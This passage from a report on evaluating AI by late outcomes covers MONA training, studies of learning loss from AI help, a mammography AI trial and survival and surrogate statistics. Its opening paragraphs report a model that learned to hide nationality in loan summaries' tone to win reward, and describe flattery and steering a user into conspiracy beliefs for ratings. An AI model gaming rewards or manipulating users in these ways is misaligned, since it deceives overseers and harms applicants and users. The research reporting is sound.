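Another experiment compared judging a model's work directly with judging it by the decision that followed. A model summarized loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries alone. It was supposed to ignore nationality, but the researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this when approval depended on how a rater judged the summary. The hidden signals returned when Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model went on to make.

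Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that RLHS addresses a different problem. A single flattering answer is a one-step hack, which MONA cannot fix. If the overseer were a user with a thumbs-up button, MONA would reward flattery just as the GPT-4o update did. MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer fails to understand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, when they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They propose it for much more capable systems, and for special cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

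Hindsight therefore seems most suitable for single answers whose outcome is easy to verify and hard for the AI system to influence, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Foresight is better when a system acts over many steps and can affect the evidence about its own success, provided that the overseer can judge each step. For example, a system could turn Bob, an imagined user, into a conspiracy theorist, and training on the sum of his ratings would reward it for doing so. Under MONA, a sensible overseer would judge the first conspiracy video in isolation and reject it. If Bob had already converted, though, his immediate ratings would favour more such videos, and only the overseer's disapproval could outweigh them.

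Farquhar and colleagues would let the overseer use a prediction market or even a whole research project to make the forecast, as long as the approval does not depend on what the system's own action went on to cause. A developer could also study how advice from human experts turned out and use the results to teach overseers what to look for.

The dispute is about what to reward during training, so it is no reason for evaluators to stop collecting late outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues could tell that ordinary training had produced worse code only because they had thorough tests that neither model was trained on. A developer who trains on hindsight ratings needs a similar safeguard, such as a set of late outcomes kept out of the training data.

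## Judging AI help by what people can later do without it

AI can produce excellent code, answers and research ideas while the person who asked for them learns nothing. If that person later has to do similar work alone, or check an AI system that does it, the evaluator also needs to measure how well they perform without help.

### Performance during practice and learning

Psychologists distinguished performance from learning long before chatbots. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define performance as what a person does during practice, and measure learning by what the person retains in the long term or can transfer to new problems. Performance is often a poor guide to learning, and can overstate or understate it. They cite early research on animals and motor skills in which learning took place without any visible change in performance.

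An AI assistant can raise a person's performance by doing the part of a task the person would have learned from. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) examines this problem for people who judge whether evidence supports a claim. Suppose the claim is that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, but the only trial studied trained athletes. The right response is to withhold judgment. Someone who trusts the assistant can copy that verdict without asking whether the trial studied the right people. But if they are asked which change to the trial would alter the verdict, they have to apply the rule that a trial must study the people the claim is about, because the verdict does not contain the answer.

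In Trattner's model, each check a person makes adds one unit of strength to the memory of a rule, and reading an explanation without checking adds only a fraction of a unit, ε. People check less when the assistant seems more reliable. If ε is 0.1 and forgetting is ignored, a person who checks 15 of 20 practice claims and only reads the explanations for the rest gains 15 + 5 × 0.1 = 15.5 units. A person who checks five gains 5 + 15 × 0.1 = 6.5, even if both hand in 20 correct answers. People could therefore learn less from an assistant that is always right than from one known to make mistakes. Trattner has simulated this prediction but not tested it on people, and it depends heavily on ε. Beginners often learn well from worked examples, so ε could be higher for them. If it were 0.8, the two people would gain 19 and 17 units.

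### Tests soon after practice

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of practising mathematics among about 1,000 pupils. The experiment took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*. Some classes practised without AI, some with an unrestricted chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a tutor version that gave hints without revealing the answer. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

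KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with the unrestricted chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on the exam. Pupils with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the exam as pupils who had practised alone. The tutor's hints largely prevented the harm to exam scores, but the gain in practice did not measurably improve them.

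The harm from the unrestricted chatbot is less certain than these percentages suggest. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, reanalysed the data on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Compared with no AI | Practice | Exam | 95% confidence interval for the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | +0.137 | −0.054 | −0.124 to +0.015 |
| Tutor with hints | +0.361 | −0.004 | −0.042 to +0.033 |

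The 17% drop amounts to about five points out of 100, because scores were already low. Its interval includes zero. Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classrooms to each kind of practice, so the 2,848 observations came from only 44 independent units. The original calculation gives *p* = 0.02 for the drop, but a correction suited to so few classrooms gives about 0.11. The estimate also shrinks to −0.020 without adjusting for differences between teachers.

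The result for the tutor is firmer because its interval excludes any exam gain above 0.033, less than a tenth of the gain in practice. But the pupils took the exam minutes after practice, so both results are weak evidence of what they retained.

AI help may also affect how long people keep trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 354 people online to work through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, a randomly chosen group had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had already been given the solutions. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

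On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people in the AI group could pass this filter by copying. In total, exclusions removed 3% of the AI group and 26% of the control group. In the worst case, this imbalance explains the whole difference in solving. If the researchers had also removed 26% of the AI group, and the extra people removed had solved none of the last three problems, the rest of the group would have solved about 75% on average.

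Liu and colleagues recognized the problem and ran a second experiment with 667 people, using an initial test without AI to decide whom to exclude. This time the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group solved 77%. The AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gaps were wider in a smaller experiment on reading comprehension, where the AI group solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

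The way people used the AI seems to matter. In the second fraction experiment, those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, and the more motivated ones may have preferred hints. All three experiments tested people immediately after the AI was removed, so some of the skipping may have come from brief irritation at losing it.

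### A gap that the delay did not cause

Researchers have to give the same test more than once to find out whether such a loss grows. Bergh and Vassar (2026) did this in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, which analyzed results from 55 computer science students. The students had 30 minutes to complete three short C programs, using either ChatGPT or a web search without AI features. They then answered ten questions about the tasks and their code without looking at the code, and answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

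| Average score (0 to 1) | ChatGPT | Web search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks | 0.89 | 0.69 | +0.20 |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 0.41 | 0.53 | −0.12 |
| Recall after 48 hours | 0.39 | 0.52 | −0.13 |

ChatGPT's benefit turns into a loss when the measure switches from assisted programming to unaided recall. The middle row shows that the loss was already there at the end of the session. Without that row, the loss could be mistaken for an effect of the two-day delay. With the measure held constant, the delay adds only 0.01 to the gap, and Bergh and Vassar found no significant difference in how much the groups forgot.

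With 55 students, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in forgetting. The first quiz may also have refreshed the students' memories and slowed forgetting in both groups. The students never had to write new code without help, which is different from recalling a program. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier study of Python beginners in which AI improved coding but had no significant effect on retention, either immediately or a week later.

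If the pattern holds elsewhere, evaluators could detect much of the harm with a short unassisted test on the first day. They would need the later test mainly to check that the gap stays the same.

### Study time on a mathematics platform

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for the effects of AI in ten years of records from ALEKS, a commercial platform for learning mathematics. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, in which the student has to manipulate a plot on the screen. Their model was

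average log time = usual level for the topic + general level that quarter + β · *w* · *k*,

where *w* is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, and *k* is the number of quarters since ChatGPT's release. For college students, β was −0.0284. After 11 quarters, the time they spent on word problems had therefore fallen to e^(−0.0284 × 11), or 73%, of what the trend for graph problems would predict. High-school students' time fell by 31% and middle-school students' by 9%, with no detectable change in the fifth grade.

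To check whether students had simply become more efficient, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at placement tests, which colleges use to assign students to mathematics courses. Response times on word problems fell by about 12% relative to graph problems in unsupervised tests, but did not fall in supervised tests.

The answers diverged as well. On randomly assigned questions in supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the 11 quarters. This would lower a student's chance of being right from 60% to about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. Without supervision, an online test meant to measure students' unassisted performance may largely measure their chatbots' performance instead.

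The 25% drop is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe AI use directly, and the study-time data and the placement data cover different people, so nobody can link a student's wrong answer to that student's hurried practice. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

The 11 quarters measure time since ChatGPT came out rather than since a student practised, so they are also not a horizon in the sense used here. The decline could grow from quarter to quarter because more students use chatbots, even if the effect on each student stays the same.

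### AI designed for teaching

Other evidence points the opposite way. In *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform*, Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 60 high-school students to study a chapter on brain development. Half read it as a digital textbook, and half used Learn Your Way, an experimental Google platform that turns a chapter into simpler text with quizzes, slides, audio lessons and other formats.

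The students who used Learn Your Way averaged 77% (9.2 out of 12) on a test immediately afterwards, compared with 68% (8.2) for the textbook group. On a shorter test three to seven days later, they averaged 78% (4.7 out of 6) and the textbook group averaged 67% (4.0), so the advantage lasted.

This small study by Google researchers provides borderline evidence. The researchers used one-sided tests, which check only for an advantage in the expected direction, and got *p*-values of about 0.03. Two-sided tests would give about 0.06. All the Learn Your Way students also took quizzes, which a plain textbook does not offer, and they studied for an average of 31 minutes, compared with 22 for the textbook group. Study time did not predict scores in the researchers' analysis, but with groups of 30, the analysis could easily have missed such a relation. Adding a comparison group that used a textbook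 with the same quizzes would help show what the AI contributed.

The difference in time is worth comparing with that in the programming experiment, where the ChatGPT group worked for 16 minutes instead of 24 and remembered less. The studies differ too much to attribute the results to time alone. Still, study time is an early measure that most software already records, and a large fall in it would be a good reason to add an unassisted test.

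*AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) cites an experiment in which physics undergraduates used an AI tutor designed for particular lessons. They did better on an immediate test than students in an active-learning class, which is a more demanding comparison than a textbook. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also cite work by Lira and colleagues, who found that people wrote better without AI after practising with it. These results, along with those for the tutor in Bastani and colleagues' experiment, make it hard to defend a general claim that AI help weakens learning, so an evaluator has to test the particular way a tool gives help.

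### Professionals

An employer may care more about the work than about what the employee learns from it. In an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, which Trattner describes, management consultants did better on data-science tasks while they had GPT-4. When they later answered questions on their own, they had not lost any skill, but they knew no more than consultants who had relied on the usual online sources. That is a good result for a firm that only needed the tasks done, but not for one that hoped to turn its consultants into data analysts.

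The result was less favourable for programmers learning an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code). In the randomized study that Shintani cites, those who had AI assistance scored lower on a later quiz. This matters if the same programmers will have to maintain the code they wrote.

People may also lose skills they already have. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence on colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. In a randomized trial with 685 patients, software that flags suspicious spots raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a different study of colonoscopies performed without AI, that share fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors began using AI routinely.

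Sánchez treats the second result as a signal that needs further research. A before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened if the doctors had never used AI. The patients may have changed, for example, or the doctors may have become busier.

### Comparing a person with an alternative history

*Residual Human States*, a framework that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues introduced in October 2026, makes this missing comparison part of the definition. It describes what a person carries forward from working with AI. For a delay *d* after the last use,

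residual effect at *d* = the average of [person's state at *d* after history A − person's state at *d* after history B].

This is a treatment effect whose outcome is the person's state. A *history* records which systems the person used, how those systems helped, on which tasks, and how long the gaps between uses were. History B can also include AI, such as a tutor that gives only hints or an assistant that responds only after the person has tried. The state can include skill, judgement, motivation, biases and the tendency to rely on AI.

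The residual effect is different from the drop in score when the AI is taken away. For example, a lawyer might draft contracts that score 90 with AI and 60 without it. The 30-point gap measures how useful the tool is, and would exist even if the tool had not changed the lawyer. The residual effect compares the 60 with what the lawyer would have scored, without AI, after spending the same months drafting unaided. If that score is 70, the effect is −10, and if it is 55, the effect is +5. If the lawyer started at 50, a before-and-after comparison would show a 10-point improvement in both cases.

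The choice of history B can determine whether an effect appears to last. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen with 375 people who held a strong misconception about psychology. Some discussed the misconception with an AI that corrected it, while others had a neutral conversation with an AI or read an accurate textbook passage. The table gives the difference in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, between the corrective conversation and each alternative.

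| Alternative | Immediately | After two months |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral AI conversation | −36.6 | −20.8 |
| Textbook passage | −9.8 | −8.2 |

The benefit over the neutral conversation shrank by almost 16 points. Only six of those points came from belief rebounding in the corrected group. The other ten came from the neutral group, whose belief fell although nobody had corrected it. This may be partly because the experiment targeted each person's strongest misconception, and extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the average. How much each group contributed is uncertain, because 20% of the neutral group had dropped out by two months, compared with 12% and 8% of the other groups. The researchers detected no change in the benefit over the textbook passage.

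A single score can also hide the lasting effects of AI help. In another experiment that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss, 86 medical students practised diagnosis, some of them with a simulated AI that was systematically wrong on one type of case. When the students who had used the AI later worked without it, they made errors on 26% of such cases, against 1% for students who had practised alone. On other cases they made slightly fewer errors than the control group. A test with few cases of the type the AI got wrong would have missed most of the harm.

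Evaluators can use the framework to decide what to compare, but not which abilities are worth keeping. The studies were chosen to illustrate the framework, so they don't show how common lasting effects are.

### If AI is always available

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues accept part of the objection that it is pointless to test people without a tool they will always have. They do not treat unassisted performance as better in itself, and they consider many tasks safe to delegate. They use the term *governable dependence* for reliance on AI that others can observe, that suits the person's role, and that preserves the abilities the role still requires.

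Availability can be put into numbers. Let *a* be the share of tasks done with AI, *g* the gain on those tasks and *l* the loss of performance on the rest. AI improves the average result when

*a* · *g* > (1 − *a*) · *l*.

If the colonoscopy figures all applied to one hospital, *g* would be about 14 percentage points and *l* would be 6. Doctors would then find adenomas in more patients overall as long as they used AI in over 30% of procedures. In a second trial that Sánchez reviews, the gain was only about 9 points, which raises the threshold to 40%. A hospital that uses the software almost every time could come out well ahead even if the loss of skill is real. The calculation is rough because it mixes results from different hospitals and assumes that doctors with weaker skills still get the full benefit of the software.

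That assumption fails if people need the skill to notice the AI's mistakes. Trattner cites an experiment in which correct AI advice raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points and wrong advice reduced it by about 15. At those rates, average accuracy improves if the advice is right more than 38% of the time. But a higher average isn't enough where a single error can kill a patient, and a doctor who is there to catch such errors has to be able to recognize them.

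A skill can also matter because other skills depend on it. Few adults need to calculate with fractions by hand, but Liu and colleagues point out that pupils who don't understand fractions can't go on to algebra. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, Hamsa Bastani worries that people who use AI as a crutch will not build the skills they need to use it well. This is plausible, but the experiments on AI practice described here did not follow learners long enough to test it.

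The objection therefore holds when someone uses AI to reformat a bibliography, because mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, and no later skill depends on the work. It does not hold for a trainee who will later have to approve an AI system's diagnoses.

If that trainee will always have the AI, it may make more sense to test them with it than without it. Testers could plant errors in the AI's output and compare how many the trainee catches with how many are caught by people who trained differently. A hospital that expects outages should instead test its doctors without AI after several months of routine use, and compare them with colleagues who kept doing some procedures unaided.

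## Collecting outcomes that arrive late

A hospital that wants to know how months of routine AI use affect its doctors has to plan the comparison before it introduces the software, because afterwards it will have no doctors working without AI to compare them with. Good records can sometimes replace this planning, as they do for code, but most late outcomes are lost unless someone has arranged to collect them.

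### Planning the study

The evaluator should settle five things in this order:

1. Fix the outcome, the measurement dates and the *primary horizon*, which is the delay whose result will decide the question. Publish this plan before collecting any data.
2. Assign people, teams or tasks at random.
3. Keep a holdout until the last measurement date.
4. Record the model version, prompt and settings behind every piece of work.
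5. Repeat the same measure at every date.

The horizon alone does not tell the evaluator how long the study will take. If people join over several months and records arrive late, then

length of study = enrolment period + horizon + reporting delay.

A company that collects AI-written modules for six months and judges each one a year after delivery needs at least 18 months.

Measurements at two dates can show that an effect has changed but not whether it has levelled off. Suppose a tool's effect is +8 at delivery and +5 after three months. It could then stay at +5 or fall below zero. If a third measurement at six months gives +3.5, the second drop was half the size of the first. If the drops keep halving every three months, the effect will settle at +2.

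Random assignment works badly if people in different groups influence one another, as when developers with an assistant review the code of colleagues without one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines that nobody has yet tested in practice, recommends choosing the unit of randomization to account for such influences. For these developers, that means assigning whole teams, which leaves fewer independent units, as in the classroom experiment on mathematics practice.

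Companies like to keep a holdout small because it is costly. A 5% holdout affects a tenth as many people as an equal split, but it makes the standard error of the estimate 2.3 times as large, which matters when the late effect is small.

If graders become stricter over the year, old work will seem to have aged badly. To prevent this, the evaluator can save a copy of each piece at delivery, then have the same graders score the saved and current copies together, without telling them which is which. If an AI model does the grading, the evaluator should rescore everything with one version of that model.

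### Staged results in a cancer-screening trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) shows how to plan for early and late results together. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). In the trial's AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms scored 10, and one read the rest. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the hospital's imaging system randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard double reading.

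The main danger was that a single reader would miss cancers, so the researchers chose *interval cancers* as the primary outcome. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. The researchers also planned an earlier check so they would not have to wait years to discover a serious failure.

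| Stage | Measure, per 1,000 women | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check after 80,000 women | Cancers found at screening | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| All women | Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| All women, after two years of follow-up | Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that the safety check had a threshold set in advance. They could have halted the trial if the AI group's detection rate had been as low as 3 per 1,000, against the usual 5. They had a preliminary answer a week after extracting the data. Apart from the principal investigator, the participating radiologists did not learn the result until enrolment had ended, so it could not influence how they read the mammograms.

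The second analysis, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), reported 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other group, an increase of 29%. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms was almost the same.

The higher count of detected cancers could not settle the question, because it does not show which cancers the readers missed. Suppose AI-supported reading had found 100 extra slow-growing cancers but missed 24 fast-growing ones that double reading would have caught. The total would still have been 76 higher, and interval cancers would have risen by about a quarter. Some of the 76 extra cancers might also never have harmed anyone; 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Lång and colleagues mention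 tomosynthesis as a precedent. This three-dimensional form of breast X-ray finds more cancers than mammography, but researchers have not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

The final result came in January 2026, almost five years after the first women enrolled. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* that the AI group's interval-cancer rate was 0.88 times that of the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new procedure is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, and the top of the interval is just below that limit. The early and late results therefore agreed, and a hospital that had adopted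 the procedure after the second analysis would have had no reason to reverse that decision.

The late advantage is smaller than the early one and much less certain, since the interval includes the possibility of no difference. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. Randomization should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers to begin with. Apart from chance, the remaining 65 must be cancers that standard reading would find at a later round or that would never have caused symptoms. These possibilities have very different consequences for patients, and the trial's results so far don't distinguish between them. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would have done no harm) or deaths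 from breast cancer.

### Work that is still in use when the study ends

MASAI followed every woman for at least two years. Evaluators of AI-assisted work often have to stop sooner, while much of the work is still in use. They then know only its minimum lifetime, the same *censoring* that affected the untouched lines of code in *Will It Survive?*

Suppose a team delivers ten scripts at different times during a year and records when each one has to be replaced. Five are replaced after 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9 months. The other five are still in use when the study ends, after 3, 5, 8, 12 and 12 months. The standard way to use all ten is the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*. At each replacement, it takes the share of scripts under observation that survive, then multiplies these shares together:

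share still in use = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …,

where *n* is the number of scripts under observation just before a replacement and *d* is the number replaced at that moment.

| Month | Scripts under observation | Replaced | Share surviving this step | Estimated share still in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 55% |
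| 9 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 37% |

The script last seen at three months counts in the first two rows and then drops out of the calculation. It contributes what the team knows about it, without any guess about what happened next. The common shortcuts all involve such a guess:

| Treatment of the five scripts still in use | In use after 6 months | In use after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan–Meier estimate | 55% | 37% |
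| Leave them out | 20% | 0% |
| Count them as replaced when last seen | 40% | 0% |
| Count them as lasting the whole year | 60% | 50% |

Leaving out the scripts that have not failed is the worst error, because only failed scripts remain. The team could instead study only scripts delivered at least a year ago, but that would exclude every newer script, including those it has already replaced.

The estimate assumes that scripts which drop out of observation would have lasted as long as those that remain. This is reasonable if they drop out only because the study ended, but not if the team stops tracking scripts it is about to abandon. The newest scripts also have the shortest follow-up and probably come from the newest AI model, so the left end of the curve describes all the models and the right end only the oldest. The evaluator should therefore draw a separate curve for each model version,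 which requires far more than ten scripts. Even with all ten in one curve, the 12-month estimate has a standard error of about 19 percentage points.

### Signs that a long study has gone wrong

Some people leave a study before late outcomes are collected. The clearest sign of this is a difference in completion rates between groups. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which people gave up AI assistants, with a control group that did so for one day. In the treatment group, 86% of people completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the control group. The researchers' statistical method assumes that, after accounting for the recorded data, those who left are like those who stayed.

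*Lee bounds* don't need this assumption, but they do assume that the treatment changes dropout in only one direction. Here the evaluator would remove about 36 of the 263 people who finished in the treatment group to make the completion rates equal. Removing the 36 with the highest scores gives the lowest plausible effect, and removing the 36 with the lowest scores gives the highest. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), dropout differed between groups in two of four experiments, but the AI's advantage stayed above zero even at the lower bound.

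**Some people refuse to work without AI.** METR found in early 2025 that AI made experienced developers 19% slower. In another experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026) asked 57 open-source developers to list their planned tasks, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. More developers declined to take part than in the earlier study, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

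If developers hold back tasks before the draw, the remaining tasks are no longer typical but can still be compared fairly, whereas abandoning tasks after the draw makes the comparison itself unfair. Developers from the first experiment took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR believes the true gain is probably larger and is considering shorter experiments with better pay, or fixed tasks. A short experiment can still measure late outcomes for code. Developers could work without AI for two weeks and then return to their usual tools while the evaluator follows the code from those two weeks for a year. This would not work for skills, because the developers' later use of AI might change them.

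**Control participants start using AI.** *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that 13% of its control group used AI. The researchers looked for traces such as excerpts from a chatbot conversation, and for answers that grew abruptly after the person left the page. They kept everyone in their assigned group, which preserves the benefits of randomization but probably understates the effect of AI compared with no access.

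In a long study, this problem can make the assistant's effect seem to fade when it hasn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using an assistant always adds 10 points. At the start, 85% of the treatment group and 5% of the control group use one, so the groups' average scores differ by 8 points. A year later, usage is 90% and 60%, so the scores differ by 3 points. An evaluator who has recorded usage can divide each difference in scores by the difference in usage, which gives 10 points both times. This works only if assignment affects scores solely by changing who uses the assistant.

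**Tests with large effects end early.** Teams tend to stop tests early when they are going badly or show very large benefits, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Long experiments therefore show few large effects, and especially few harmful ones. If none of a company's year-long tests ever showed serious harm, the company may have stopped the harmful ones early. It could choose some ordinary changes at random for long follow-up and, as in MASAI, decide in advance what would justify stopping.

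**Choosing the horizon after seeing the results makes a false alarm more likely.** If a tool has no effect and an evaluator tests it at five dates with the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%, assuming the five results are independent. Results from the same people are usually correlated, which lowers the figure but doesn't remove the problem. An odd date, such as day 44, is suspicious unless the published plan contains it. The 33 guidelines recommend a threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI, which would reduce the 23% to about 2.5%.

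**Short tests overrepresent frequent users.** Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments include too many active users and may miss inactive ones. Suppose half of a chatbot's users visit daily and the other half have a one-in-thirty chance of visiting on any day. A one-week test will include all of the first half but only 21% of the second. If a change has an effect of +4 on daily users and −2 on occasional ones, the average measured effect will be about +3. After three months, when 95% of the occasional users have appeared, it will be about +1. The effect seems to fade although it has not changed for anyone. Reporting results separately for frequent and occasional users would reveal this. A better remedy is to sample from the full list of users at the start and follow everyone sampled, whether they visit or not.

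### When the model changes before the result arrives

When the model behind an assistant changes or disappears during a study, the damage depends on what the evaluator is judging. If the team recorded that a module was written with version 1 in January, the evaluator can still judge in December how that module aged, even if version 1 is no longer available. But a developer who has used the assistant all year has worked with every version, so long-term effects on that developer are hard to attribute to any one of them.

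For people and processes, Sigerson and colleagues suggest treating the outcome as the result of a sequence:

outcome in month *t* = *Y*ₜ(*Z*₁, *Z*₂, …, *Z*ₜ),

where *Z*₁ is the version in use in the first month, *Z*₂ the version in the second, and so on. A holdout without the assistant then shows the effect of the whole sequence. This is useful to an employer who has to decide whether to keep a subscription that updates itself, but it can't show what the latest version would have done if people had used it from the start.

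Staggered starts can partly provide that answer. Suppose a company randomly divides its teams into three groups. Group A gets the assistant in January, group B gets it in July, when version 2 replaces version 1, and group C goes without it all year. Comparing A with C in June gives the effect of six months with version 1, and comparing B with C in December gives the same for version 2. Both effects are measured after six months, so any difference between them reflects the version or something else that changed between June and December. Comparing A with B in December shows whether A's extra six months with version 1 still matter.

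The evaluator can also freeze the version, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends. This suits a hospital that has to approve one specific product, and it is easiest with software that the hospital can run itself. The result is clear, but the tool may be out of date by the time it arrives. Users can also change how they work with a frozen version. MASAI used version 1.7.0 of its software, yet the gain in detection went from 20% at the safety check to 29% in the full analysis. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and come to trust it more, although chance could also explain a change of that size.

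An old trial can help test a new model if the researchers keep its inputs and outcomes. Lång and colleagues planned to store the MASAI mammograms so that they could run updated algorithms on them. The control group's images would be particularly useful because AI had no influence on which cancers the radiologists found. Researchers could learn within days whether a new algorithm flags many of the 93 or so women in this group who later had interval cancers, without also flagging many healthy women. Such a result would be promising, but it would not show whether radiologists would act on the algorithm's warnings.

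Software teams can do something similar by saving the task, the prompt and the state of the code. When a late fault appears, they can give the current model the same task and see whether it makes the same mistake. This would be easy with the Linux patch. An evaluator could ask a new model to make the same conversion several times and count how often it drops the `__read_mostly` hint. If it never does, the old result is a poor guide to whether the new model will cause that fault. The new model may still make new mistakes that no old record can reveal, so the evaluator also has to track its work from the day the team adopts it.

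## Predicting late outcomes from early measurements

A company that must choose between two AI assistants this month can't wait a year to see how well the work holds up, so it has to forecast the late outcome from what it can measure now. Medical researchers have relied on such forecasts for decades, including one that went badly wrong.

After a heart attack, many people have extra, badly timed heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect that they would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient to see whether they suppressed the extra beats. By March 1989, the drugs had worked in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, whom the researchers randomly assigned to continue with a drug or take a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989)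 gives the results for two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients taking them, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial.

Every patient in the comparison had passed the early test, so a doctor who looked only at heartbeats would have prescribed the drugs to them.

In the same year, the statistician Ross Prentice's *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989) proposed a strict rule for early measures. A measure counts as a "surrogate" only if testing whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. Researchers usually restate *Prentice's criterion* as the condition that, once we know a person's early measure, knowing whether they had the treatment doesn't help us predict their late outcome. For CAST, this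 would mean that patients on a drug died at the same rate as placebo patients with the same number of extra beats. The drugs reduced extra beats but increased deaths, so they must have done some harm that the count of beats did not capture.

### The surrogate index

A single early measure will rarely meet this condition. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a *surrogate index*, which is a prediction of the late outcome. Their method needs two sets of data. The past data contain early measures, background characteristics and the late outcome, but need not include anyone who had the new treatment. The new experiment supplies everything except the late outcome. The evaluator then proceeds as follows:

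1. In the past data, fit a model of the average late outcome *Y* for given early measures *S* and background characteristics *X*: *h*(*S*, *X*) = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*].
2. In the new experiment, assign people or tasks at random and record *S* and *X* for each.
3. Compute *h*(*S*, *X*) for each of them.
4. Subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's:

predicted late effect = average *h* with the tool − average *h* without it.

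A company's records might show that a software module needs 5 hours of repair in its first year, plus 2 hours for every fault that reviewers found at delivery and half an hour for every point of complexity. If an assistant in a new experiment reduces faults by 1 per module but adds 6 points of complexity, the predicted effect is 2 × (−1) + 0.5 × 6 = 1 extra hour of repair per module. Without the index, the company would know that faults fell and complexity rose, but would have to guess which mattered more.

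Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme for people on welfare. A randomized trial with 5,445 people in Riverside had already shown that the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set this result aside and tried to predict it from the trial's first few quarters, taking the past data from 13,725 people at three other sites.

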